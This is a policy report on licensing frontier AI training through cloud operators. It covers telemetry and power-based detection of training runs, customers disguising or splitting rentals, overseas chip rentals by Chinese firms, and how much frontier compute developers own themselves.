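| Chips reserved and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the cluster working | Partly, and the work would probably slow down |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Partly, and the work would probably slow down |
| Code, training data and settings | Not normally | The operator would need the customer's permission to look |

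Researchers expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between the machines and little internet traffic. Six commercial providers, large and small, told them that they often already collect data on such activity to improve their services.

A big cluster is easy to notice from its power draw. At about one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the other equipment, 32,500 chips would draw over 30 megawatts. But Ansari points out that an operator can't tell from a high reading alone whether the customer is training AI, simulating the climate or running financial models. The operator would need to look at how the power changes from moment to moment.

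### How accurately can software recognise training?

Researchers have built classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell one kind of computing job from another. Heim and colleagues cite one trained on records of over 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. They doubted it would do as well in a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

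Three studies from 2026 address the question more directly. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The 1,404 runs they recorded, on nine chip models, included training, inference (using a finished AI model) and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Their classifier correctly identified 98.2% of 30-second samples as training or not training. It did almost as well on a chip model that was not in its training data.

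The classifier also labelled 3.06% of the other samples as training. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of the 2,880 samples produced by a chip that ran a chatbot all day. The errors would probably be concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the number would vary a lot between customers. An operator would have to combine results from many chips over several hours before accusing anyone.

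A sensor outside the chip can also distinguish training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. Training was most recognisable when the software updated the model's weights, a step that inference lacks. The speed of the chip's memory limits this step, so the power briefly drops.

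Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from outside the building. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, using less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the power draw of the whole data center rises and falls with it. The timing drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that tracks a drifting signal.

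With five minutes of simulated data, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of cases with no training run. The meter must take at least two readings a second, and none can average over more than half a second, or the rhythm disappears. In April, Ansari noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. There is now an estimate, but only from simulations. Because the method detects a rhythm rather than training itself, other equipment with a similar cycle could set it off.

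### Customers who disguise their work

Until this year, researchers had measured accuracy mostly on users who did nothing to hide their work. All three 2026 studies also tested attempts to disguise it.

Rahman and Tajdari alternated for five rounds between disguising training runs and retraining the classifier to detect them. They inserted idle time, slowed the chips down, imitated cryptocurrency mining and mixed training with up to twenty times as much inference. The classifier detected every run whose disguise it had been trained on, and its accuracy on unfamiliar disguises averaged 92%.

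The classifier did worst, at 43–87%, when the evader had studied an earlier version of it. One evasion method was to run a copy of that earlier version and continue training only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%. The lowest scores came from LoRA, a technique that adapts an existing model by training a small set of added numbers. Those scores are less worrying for a licensing regime because a developer couldn't rely on LoRA to build a frontier model from scratch.

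Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. Their classifier caught at least 99% of runs using three of them, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. It caught only 48% to 88% of runs using the fourth, which mixed LoRA with inference. Adding a rule that detects a brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. But the researchers wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect a disguise they had not anticipated.

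Hiding the rhythm of a whole cluster also seems to take much more compute. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight strategies, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle evaded their method. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the variation increased the compute needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%. They didn't model a battery large enough to remove the rhythm by smoothing out the power draw entirely.

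These costs would deter many developers, but perhaps not one with a popular product. If that developer mixes training with inference for paying users, the inference isn't wasted, so the disguise costs much less than the experiments suggest. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will still reveal the training, because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. But to make that comparison, the operator needs to know how much text the customer processed, and operators usually don't.

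None of the studies measured a frontier-scale cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated theirs. Large runs may be easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips, partly because communication between chips is hard to hide. But the researchers invented the disguises themselves, and a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would probably try harder.

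The readings must also be genuine. In an ordinary cloud rental, the operator controls the software that collects them, and the customer can't alter it. A customer that rents the whole machine and installs its own software may be able to send false readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores whether timing changes and memory delays could reveal a chip's activity even when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. For now, an operator that rents out whole machines is better off relying on readings from power and network equipment that the customer can't reach.

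### Long leases

Large developers may lease an entire cluster for years. At 40% utilisation, 32,500 H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in three years, enough for twelve training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The total compute the customer could have used passes 10^26 FLOP after the first 90 days, even if the customer only uses the cluster to answer chatbot users. Crossing that threshold therefore isn't evidence of training, but the operator can't ignore it.

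The lease could require the customer to declare regularly what it uses the cluster for. The operator would compare each declaration with the cluster's power draw and network traffic. If a customer claimed to be running a model for public users but the cluster had hardly any internet traffic for weeks, the operator would have good reason to ask questions.

For international inspectors, Baker and colleagues propose a form of the compute accounting described earlier that uses sensors such as power meters to estimate the cluster's total computation. This requires knowing how much power a given job should use, which they list as an unsolved problem.

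### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, other software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users. Suppose a developer uses 26,000 chips to produce attempts and 6,500 to adjust the model. An operator that counted only the chips that appeared to be training would record a fifth of the total.

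The 26,000 chips would be running a model without any users, which is a clue, though a company testing a finished model would look much the same. The closest experiment is Rahman and Tajdari's, which mixed training with inference. A classifier trained only on earlier disguises caught about half of these runs, and one trained on related examples caught 87–100%. Neither their undisguised training runs nor Gargiulo and Kulp's included a large reinforcement-learning run, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would do on one.

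The agreement could make the operator's task easier by treating the attempts as part of the training run. Once the operator found any training, it would count all the chips that exchanged data with the training chips, without having to classify each one.

Better detection wouldn't help with models that become more capable by using more compute after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that might need 10^26 FLOP of training in one system but only 10^24 in another that tries many answers or reasons for longer. The training thresholds it reviews don't count inference compute, so the second system would stay below them however carefully the operator measured.

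### Runs that grow past the threshold

A developer may start a run that needs no licence and then extend it because the results are good. Suppose it rents 10,000 H100s with no end date. At 40% utilisation, the run reaches 50% of 10^26 FLOP on day 146, 80% on day 234 and the full amount on day 292. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80%. The second warning would give the developer almost two months to obtain a licence.

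If the customer rented another 30,000 chips on day 234, it would reach the threshold in only about 15 days. The operator should therefore base its warnings on the date when the customer will reach the threshold at its current speed, and recalculate that date whenever the customer adds chips. Heim and colleagues also want operators to track both the rate of computation and the total.

### Checking before the run and during it

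Before releasing any chips, an operator can estimate how much compute a customer could use by multiplying the size of the order by the longest possible rental and a high utilisation. This requires no monitoring. If the result is above the threshold but the customer isn't planning to train, a conversation is enough to correct the mistake. However, the calculation can't reveal whether the customer later changes its plans.

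Continuous metering can detect such a change, but false alarms accumulate. If Kimpson and colleagues' method tested every five-minute recording separately, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag an innocent data center about three times a day. If it instead ran one test on each day's combined recordings, at their stricter rate of 0.1%, it would raise a false alarm roughly once every three years. The daily test is much more practical, since a cluster of 32,500 H100s would complete only about 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run in that day.

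Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure that uses both checks. The operator would list the hardware it offers that could efficiently train a frontier model, and test its classifier on that hardware. Customers who wanted to rent it would have to prove their identity and declare their intended use. The classifier would check the declaration during the rental, and staff would investigate uncertain results. After an alarm, the operator would question the customer and stop the run only if the answers were unsatisfactory.

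Someone also has to decide how sensitive the classifier should be. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every training run, and a cloud provider to prefer fewer to avoid bothering legitimate customers. If operators chose the setting, they would have a commercial reason to miss some runs. The licensing body should probably choose it and test the classifier with sample jobs.

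### What usage data can give away

Customers can reasonably object to this monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of AI models, and have reconstructed users' text from the internal activity of some models. A competitor could use even the size and dates of a training run to estimate how large a developer's next model will be and when to expect it, and some cloud providers compete with their own customers.

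Rahman and Tajdari reply that their nine readings contain no code, training data or model weights, so an operator can tell whether a chip is training without seeing what the model learns. That largely answers the worry about content, but not the one about competitors. Heim and colleagues point out that operators already collect much of this information and share some customer records with other companies to prevent fraud or promote products. A customer who agreed to that hasn't necessarily agreed to government monitoring. Heim and colleagues want the terms of service to state clearly how operators collect, store and use the data.

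Operators can also take readings less often. Kimpson and colleagues need only two readings a second for a whole data center. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy hardly changed when they reduced the number of readings by a factor of 256, though they believe that fast readings make training harder to disguise. An operator could start with slow readings and take faster ones only if the first set did not match the customer's declaration.

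In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries to a model affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring a training run. A licence check doesn't require reading queries. But an operator looking for hidden training would also have to monitor clusters that serve the public, so it would need a firm rule against using the monitoring equipment to study what people ask.

Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and analyse sensor data in ways that keep it confidential. An operator could apply the same principle by keeping detailed readings from its sales staff and model developers, and deleting them after a fixed period. The licensing body would receive only the total FLOP, the type of work and any unexplained mismatch. If it collected raw readings from every operator, a single leak could expose the plans of most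 of the world's frontier developers.

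## Could a customer avoid the check by splitting its rentals?

A developer that needs 32,500 H100s for 90 days could rent a quarter of them from each of four operators. Each operator would supply 8,125 chips, which can perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at 40% utilisation. If developers needed a licence from 10^26 FLOP, each operator would see only about a quarter of the threshold. That wouldn't trigger even the first warning Egan and Heim suggested, which is set at 50% of the threshold.

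Banking regulators use the term "structuring" for splitting a large transaction so that each piece stays below a reporting limit. An operator can't detect the same tactic in rentals from its own records, however good its meters are. Ansari points out that each provider's billing records cover only its own services, so a customer that one provider has refused could spread its work over several others. He also notes that software is worse at recognising training when the job runs on several providers' machines.

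The same buyer may also rent under a different name from each operator. In this example, each operator would need a different piece of information to connect its customer to the developer.

| Operator | Customer on the contract | Chips | FLOP in 90 days | What would reveal the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer | 8,125 | 2.5 × 10^25 | A register that adds up all operators' reports |
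| B | The developer's subsidiary | 8,125 | 2.5 × 10^25 | A check of who ultimately owns the customer |
| C | A reseller | 8,125 | 2.5 × 10^25 | The reseller's own customer records |
| D | A contractor working on the developer's model | 8,125 | 2.5 × 10^25 | A question about whom the work is for |
| Total | | 32,500 | 10^26 | |

Several accounts at one operator are a smaller problem, because that operator has all the records and can compare them.

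### Could the pieces train one model?

Splitting the order would help only if the four clusters could exchange results fast enough to work together, and connections between distant sites are ordinarily much slower than those inside a cluster. But developers have a lawful reason to solve this problem, since a single site may not get enough electricity for the largest training runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that in 2025 researchers at Epoch AI judged it technically feasible to synchronise large data centers, using an example of 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. Linking four clusters of 8,125 chips would be a much smaller project, so a capable developer could probably train one model on them.

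Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a harder case, in which a developer buys many groups of chips, each too small to require registration under Scher and colleagues' rule, and connects them over ordinary internet lines. Rahman concludes that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold. The hardware would cost under $2 million for the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, about $31 million for 10^25, and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

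The cost rises steeply because coordinating more groups wastes more compute. The model would also be worse. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion network would produce a model about as good as one trained in the normal way on 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Rahman calls the extra costs "economically unpalatable" at present. Hardly anyone would pay them if they could get a licence instead, but a developer that had been refused a licence might be willing to.

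These figures are extrapolated far beyond published training runs. The largest published run to use the main technique took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman is confident that developers could cross the thresholds, but much less confident in the exact numbers above 10^26. The simulation also assumes the developer has up to two years and as much good training data as it needs.

The simulation models unregistered hardware, so it applies only loosely to rentals. Large rented clusters are technically easier to combine than hundreds of small groups. But each rental leaves a contract and billing records with an operator, so the information needed to discover the split already exists, though it is spread across four places.

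### What operators knew about their customers

Several Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that US export rules prevented them from buying. Most of the cases below involve one large rental from one operator, and none is an established example of a customer splitting its rentals to avoid a check. They are better evidence of how much operators can and want to find out about their customers.

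Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from 2025, describes a Chinese developer that rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a model. That would be roughly 2,400 chips if each server held eight, a common number. The developer had previously dealt with the data center through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began auditing end users more strictly, the data center asked the developer to use a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The data center knew who its customer was and helped make that less obvious to its suppliers.

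According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the server company Aivres introduced the Indonesian telecoms firm Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison to INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai. After INF Tech signed, Indosat bought 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Aivres for about $100 million. Lawyers considered the deal legal at the time, and Indosat's chief executive said the company applied the same regulation to American and Chinese customers. The cluster has almost seven times the 12,000,000 aggregate TPP that now triggers the Remote Access Rule.

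Intermediaries can make the customer harder to identify. Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese internet company Tencent had access to a significant portion of 15,000 Blackwell chips run by Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. According to Asianet News' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, Datasection's chief executive replied "I don't say yes; I don't say no" when asked whether Tencent was a client. A provider negotiating a contract of that size could surely insist on knowing who would use the chips.

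The largest case is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In March 2026 it was planning to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Judging by their TPP, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks at 40% utilisation. The hardware would have cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was operating about $100 million worth. An operator that depends so heavily on one customer has little reason to ask it awkward questions. ByteDance was also in talks about capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder. Using clusters in two countries would make this the closest of these cases to the four-operator example, though ByteDance had no licence threshold to avoid.

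The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centers would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that overseas capacity would be in Southeast Asia.

Operators began to look more closely at their customers when their supply of chips depended on it. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China. They would have to track their share of Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. After BIS announced the Remote Access Rule in November, the Chinese developer Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to rent B300 chips in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese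 AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot had agreed to pay about half of the price upfront, compared with the 15% or so that contracts typically require, and few operators would turn down such terms unless a rule forced them to.

Even operators willing to check may be unable to establish the facts. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. The department's agents made on-site checks with Singapore police and interviewed a Chinese businesswoman linked to the company, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The case was still open in November 2026. A cloud provider can't compel witnesses or search another company's premises, so it would often have to rely on documents that the customer supplied.

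### Adding up the pieces

The most direct remedy is a common register to which every operator reports its large rentals. The licence ledger described earlier stops a developer from reusing one licence, but it counts only compute that operators assign to licensed runs. The register would also cover customers who say they need no licence. It could hold little more than the customer's identity and owners, the number of chips, the dates and the FLOP used. Even so, it would reveal the buying plans of most large AI companies, so the licensing body would have to keep it secret from competitors and other governments.

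Operators would also have to report rentals well below the size that requires a licence. If the thresholds for reporting and licensing were both 10^26 FLOP, none of the four operators would report anything. If operators reported once a customer had used 10^25 FLOP, all four reports would arrive on day 36, when the developer had already done 40% of the run. It would be better for operators to calculate how much compute the customer could use, from the number of chips and the length of the contract, and report it on the day the customer signs.

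The export-control figure of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP might work as this reporting trigger, although it is too low for licensing. Each quarter of the order is more than ten times that size, and a buyer would need at least 43 operators to keep every piece below it. But renting just 223 Nvidia B300 chips would exceed the trigger, so operators would have to report many customers who will never train a frontier model. Reporting is much less burdensome than licensing, though, because the customer doesn't have to wait for permission.

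Triggers are easier to avoid when they apply to a building rather than a customer. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to scrutinise data centers above 10 megawatts (National Law Review, 2026). At about one kilowatt per chip, a site with 8,125 chips would draw around 8 megawatts and fall below that threshold. The Remote Access Rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centers together, but an operator still has to know about the other sites.

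To add up the rentals correctly, the register must keep a total for each ultimate owner. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule offers a starting point, but ownership doesn't always show which companies are working together. An investment group might own two laboratories that train separate models and share nothing, while two companies with different owners might be working on the same model. When a total is high, the licensing body should therefore require the companies to explain how their projects are related before it orders anyone to stop. Operators would also need to update ownership records whenever a company changed hands.

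Resellers would need to tell operators which customer actually uses the chips. Operators could put this duty in their contracts and refuse resellers who wouldn't comply. The first weeks of the Remote Access Rule suggest that such duties can hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that Nvidia's chip sellers told cloud companies to drop Chinese customers altogether if they wanted more chips, which goes further than the rule requires.

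Nvidia also reportedly had server manufacturers suspend shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes a cloud executive complaining that "no one knows how to apply for this license" while the 90 days ran out. Banks had stopped lending for Aolani's ByteDance project. Some of this disruption comes from a trade dispute and a new rule with little guidance, so look-through under a stable agreement might be less disruptive. But suppliers who fear penalties will tend to refuse whole groups of customers instead of checking each one, so a licensing body would need to give them clear procedures from the start.

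### Countermeasures for hidden clusters

A register of rentals won't help if the developer also uses chips that no reporting operator runs. Rahman recommends four countermeasures for that problem and rejects two others.

| Countermeasure | Effect on non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
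| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Cluster registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, not results of the simulation. The chip register would record every sale and transfer, and the chips' response times to a signal would show roughly where they are. Most of the cost is still to come, because current chips lack the location feature and manufacturers can't easily add it to those already in use. A register of owners could start sooner.

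Memory matters because a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that train it. Existing and proposed rules define a reportable cluster only by its speed, which leaves out some slower clusters with a lot of memory. Rahman would register any cluster that exceeds either the speed or the memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s. According to the simulation, this would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half. Ordinary research workstations with four to eight chips would stay exempt. All four clusters in the rental example are far above this limit, so they would have to be registered. The licensing body would then know which operators to expect reports from and could follow up when one failed to report.

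Whistleblowers are most useful when a scheme needs many people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of any penalty that results from their information, and the Senate has passed a bill to reward reports of chip export violations in the same way. Rahman expects a network of hundreds of small sites to need a large staff, any of whom might talk. Someone renting four large clusters needs far fewer people, because the operators run the machines. The operators' sales and compliance staff would be more likely to report the scheme, such as an employee told to put a customer's contract in another company's name.

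Investigators could also trace the payments. Rentals worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars leave bank transfers, invoices and tax records, which can show that one company is paying for another's chips. Searching those records puts little burden on the public if investigators need a specific suspicion first, but it is slow and requires foreign banks and authorities to cooperate.

### Should splitting be an offence in itself?

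US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must count transactions that they know one person made on the same day as one. A customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a federal crime, even if the money came from a legal source. Without this offence, a customer caught splitting deposits could argue that each one was permitted.

The evidence on how well the law works is mixed. Rahman says anti-money-laundering investigators can detect structuring, but gives no detection rate, and nobody can count the schemes that banks never notice. The law has also caught people it wasn't aimed at. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the tax authorities had seized money, and found that most of the money came from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

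AI developers also have ordinary reasons to rent from several operators. One operator may not have enough chips, another may be cheaper, and a second supplier is useful if the first has a fault. An offence that covered every split rental would punish normal purchasing. If the agreement counted all of an owner's rentals together, a developer that split its order openly would still need a licence for the total. The offence could then be limited to hiding the connection between rentals, for instance by lying about who owns a customer or whom it works for. It should apply equally to an operator that proposes hiding the connection.

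## How much frontier compute is never rented from a cloud?

A developer that trains on its own chips signs no rental contract, so a licence check that applied only to cloud rentals would miss that training. At the end of 2025, about half of the compute used by the five largest US developers belonged to the developer using it or its parent company.

### Who owns the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. This unit weights each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so one of Nvidia's GB200 chips counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the total to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

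Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All of them except Meta run large cloud businesses. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, so the other four held roughly 60% of the total.

But cloud companies keep many of their chips for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites the finance chief of Google's parent company, who said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. If Google kept the other half, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the four companies could have rented out at most about 47% of the world total. Subtracting Microsoft's and Amazon's own use would lower that figure, and adding smaller clouds such as CoreWeave would raise it.

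Epoch AI estimates these shares largely from Nvidia's financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and doesn't model how many chips smugglers took to China.

### Who trains on them?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Many of the other chips run recommender systems or smaller companies' models. The compute that leading developers use is therefore a better guide than the world total to how much frontier training a cloud rule would reach.

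Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an estimate for each of the five. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which SpaceX has acquired.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
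| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that rent, account for 48% of the total. Their share would be 30% if their true figures were at the bottom of the ranges and everyone else's were at the top, and 64% in the opposite case. The five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in either of these patterns, so the true share is probably well inside those limits.

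The estimates cover all AI work, but a licence would cover only training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Developers rarely disclose which chips trained a particular model, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of frontier training runs that used rented chips.

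A cloud-only rule might have missed the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the 10^26 threshold used in the examples so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, so the run that most clearly needed a licence probably took place mostly or entirely on the developer's own chips.

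The next table lists some large clusters and their owners. Except for DeepSeek's, the figures come from Epoch AI, which lists owners and users. The owner presumably also operates the cluster.

| Developer | Cluster | Size in H100-equivalents | Owner and likely operator | Would a rule on cloud rentals cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | 510,000 (May 2026) | Oracle | Yes |
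| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 (October 2025) | Microsoft | Yes, for OpenAI's share |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 690,000 (March 2026) | Amazon | Yes |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1 | 280,000 (May 2026) | SpaceXAI | Yes |
| Google | Pryor (North) | 310,000 (May 2026) | Google | Not for Google's own models |
| Meta | Prometheus | 760,000 (May 2026) | Meta | No |
| xAI | Colossus 2 | 560,000 (April 2026) | SpaceXAI | Only for capacity rented to others |
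| Alibaba | Zhangbei | 130,000 (January 2026) | Alibaba | Not for Alibaba's own models |
| DeepSeek | Cluster that trained V3 | 2,048 H800 chips (December 2024) | Probably DeepSeek or its parent, the fund High-Flyer | No |

The DeepSeek figure comes from the company's technical report on V3. Judging by its published size and training data, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it wouldn't have needed a licence even at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The figure is weak evidence of where DeepSeek trains its newer models.

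A cluster can also move from one category to the other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor SpaceXAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures would raise the rented share from 48% to 53%. Meta has also signed large rental deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, though probably few of those chips were running by the end of 2025. But Anthropic was also planning to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026.

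### Why can't an owner check itself?

An owner-operator knows better than any cloud provider whether it needs a licence, because it wrote the training code. But it has much more to lose by stopping a training run. Renting 32,500 H100s for 90 days costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, close to the 2024 price. A cloud provider that stops the run halfway loses up to $70 million in rent, and can probably rent the chips to someone else. If an owner-operator does the same, it has spent the equivalent of $70 million on an unfinished model, and a competitor may release a better one first.

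When a developer owns its data center, the licensing body also loses the cloud provider's separate records. To hide a run on Oracle's chips, OpenAI would need Oracle to lie as well. If Meta reported that its Prometheus data center had spent three months serving users, the licensing body would have no supplier's records to check that against. Some cloud providers have invested in the developers they supply, which makes them less independent, but they still keep their own records.

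Google could require its cloud division to treat Google DeepMind like any other customer. This would create a paper trail, but the same chief executive runs both and could overrule the cloud division if it refused to provide compute.

Owner-operators can still do much of the routine work. Nuclear plants keep their own accounts of uranium and plutonium, and international inspectors verify them. An AI company could similarly run the meters and file the reports, as long as outsiders tested the meters, checked the records and could order a shutdown.

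### Rules that follow the cluster

The simplest way to include these companies is to require anyone running a large enough cluster to make sure there is a licence before a frontier-scale training run begins, whether the developer is a customer or another department of the same company. Heim and colleagues' broad definition of a compute provider has this effect.

The licensing body would then need a register of clusters, listing each one's location, its chips and the company that decides how to use them, which may not be the legal owner. Outside investors or data-center developers co-own some of xAI's data centers and will co-own Meta's planned Hyperion site. Under a rule based only on legal ownership, an AI developer could put its chips in a jointly owned company and call itself a customer.

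Registering the largest clusters seems practical. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at only 86 sites. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had cited 15% from the same project. Epoch AI finds sites through public sources such as company announcements, news reports and social media, whereas a government could order companies to declare their sites.

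A register won't stop a training run, so inspectors also have to visit the sites. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to check that none leave. Stationing two inspectors at a site around the clock takes about ten people, allowing for shifts and leave, so 100 sites would need about 1,000. That is a lot of staff for a new agency, but they would cost little compared with the clusters.

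Inspectors might not have to watch every chip closely. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips that the owner says it uses only to serve customers. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only enough external bandwidth to send and receive text. The group could answer users efficiently, but many such groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the code.

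If other developers divide their compute as OpenAI did in 2025, perhaps half of their chips could work this way. Owners could no longer switch those chips to training when demand was low. The limit would also weaken as developers got better at training over slow connections. It wouldn't stop the chips from producing attempts for reinforcement learning, since for a language model those are mostly text.

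Landlords can help enforce licences where a company owns its chips but leases the building. Epoch AI's site data list no owner or user for several large sites, including a DayOne data center that had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. The landlord of such a site presumably knows who its tenant is and could be required to tell the licensing body. Where a company owns its building, the electricity supplier could report large new connections.

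### Conditions on chip sales

Chip sellers have more influence over an owner-operator than a landlord does. Under an agreement, they could sell only to buyers that promise to register their clusters, admit inspectors and get a licence for any frontier-scale run. The Remote Access Rule already uses chip sales to control what foreign data centers do with the chips.

Such conditions would soon cover most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, after one year chips sold under the new conditions would make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold, and after two years 84%. But the older chips would still be a problem, because 32,500 H100s are less than 0.2% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten count.

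Conditions on chip sales also work only if the seller and the buyer are different companies. Google designs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips, so for these chips the conditions would have to apply to the factories that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need.

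Huawei would need a separate arrangement because it both designs AI chips and runs clusters of them. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its data center in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in roughly five weeks if Huawei's chips reach the 40% utilisation assumed for H100s.

### Government and military clusters

If a government trained a model on its own cluster, its national regulator would have to license and inspect another part of the same state. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be involved in major AI projects and that states will be the most capable evaders. A national regulator would be unlikely to shut down a training run by its own country's army, so other governments would want a way to check for themselves.

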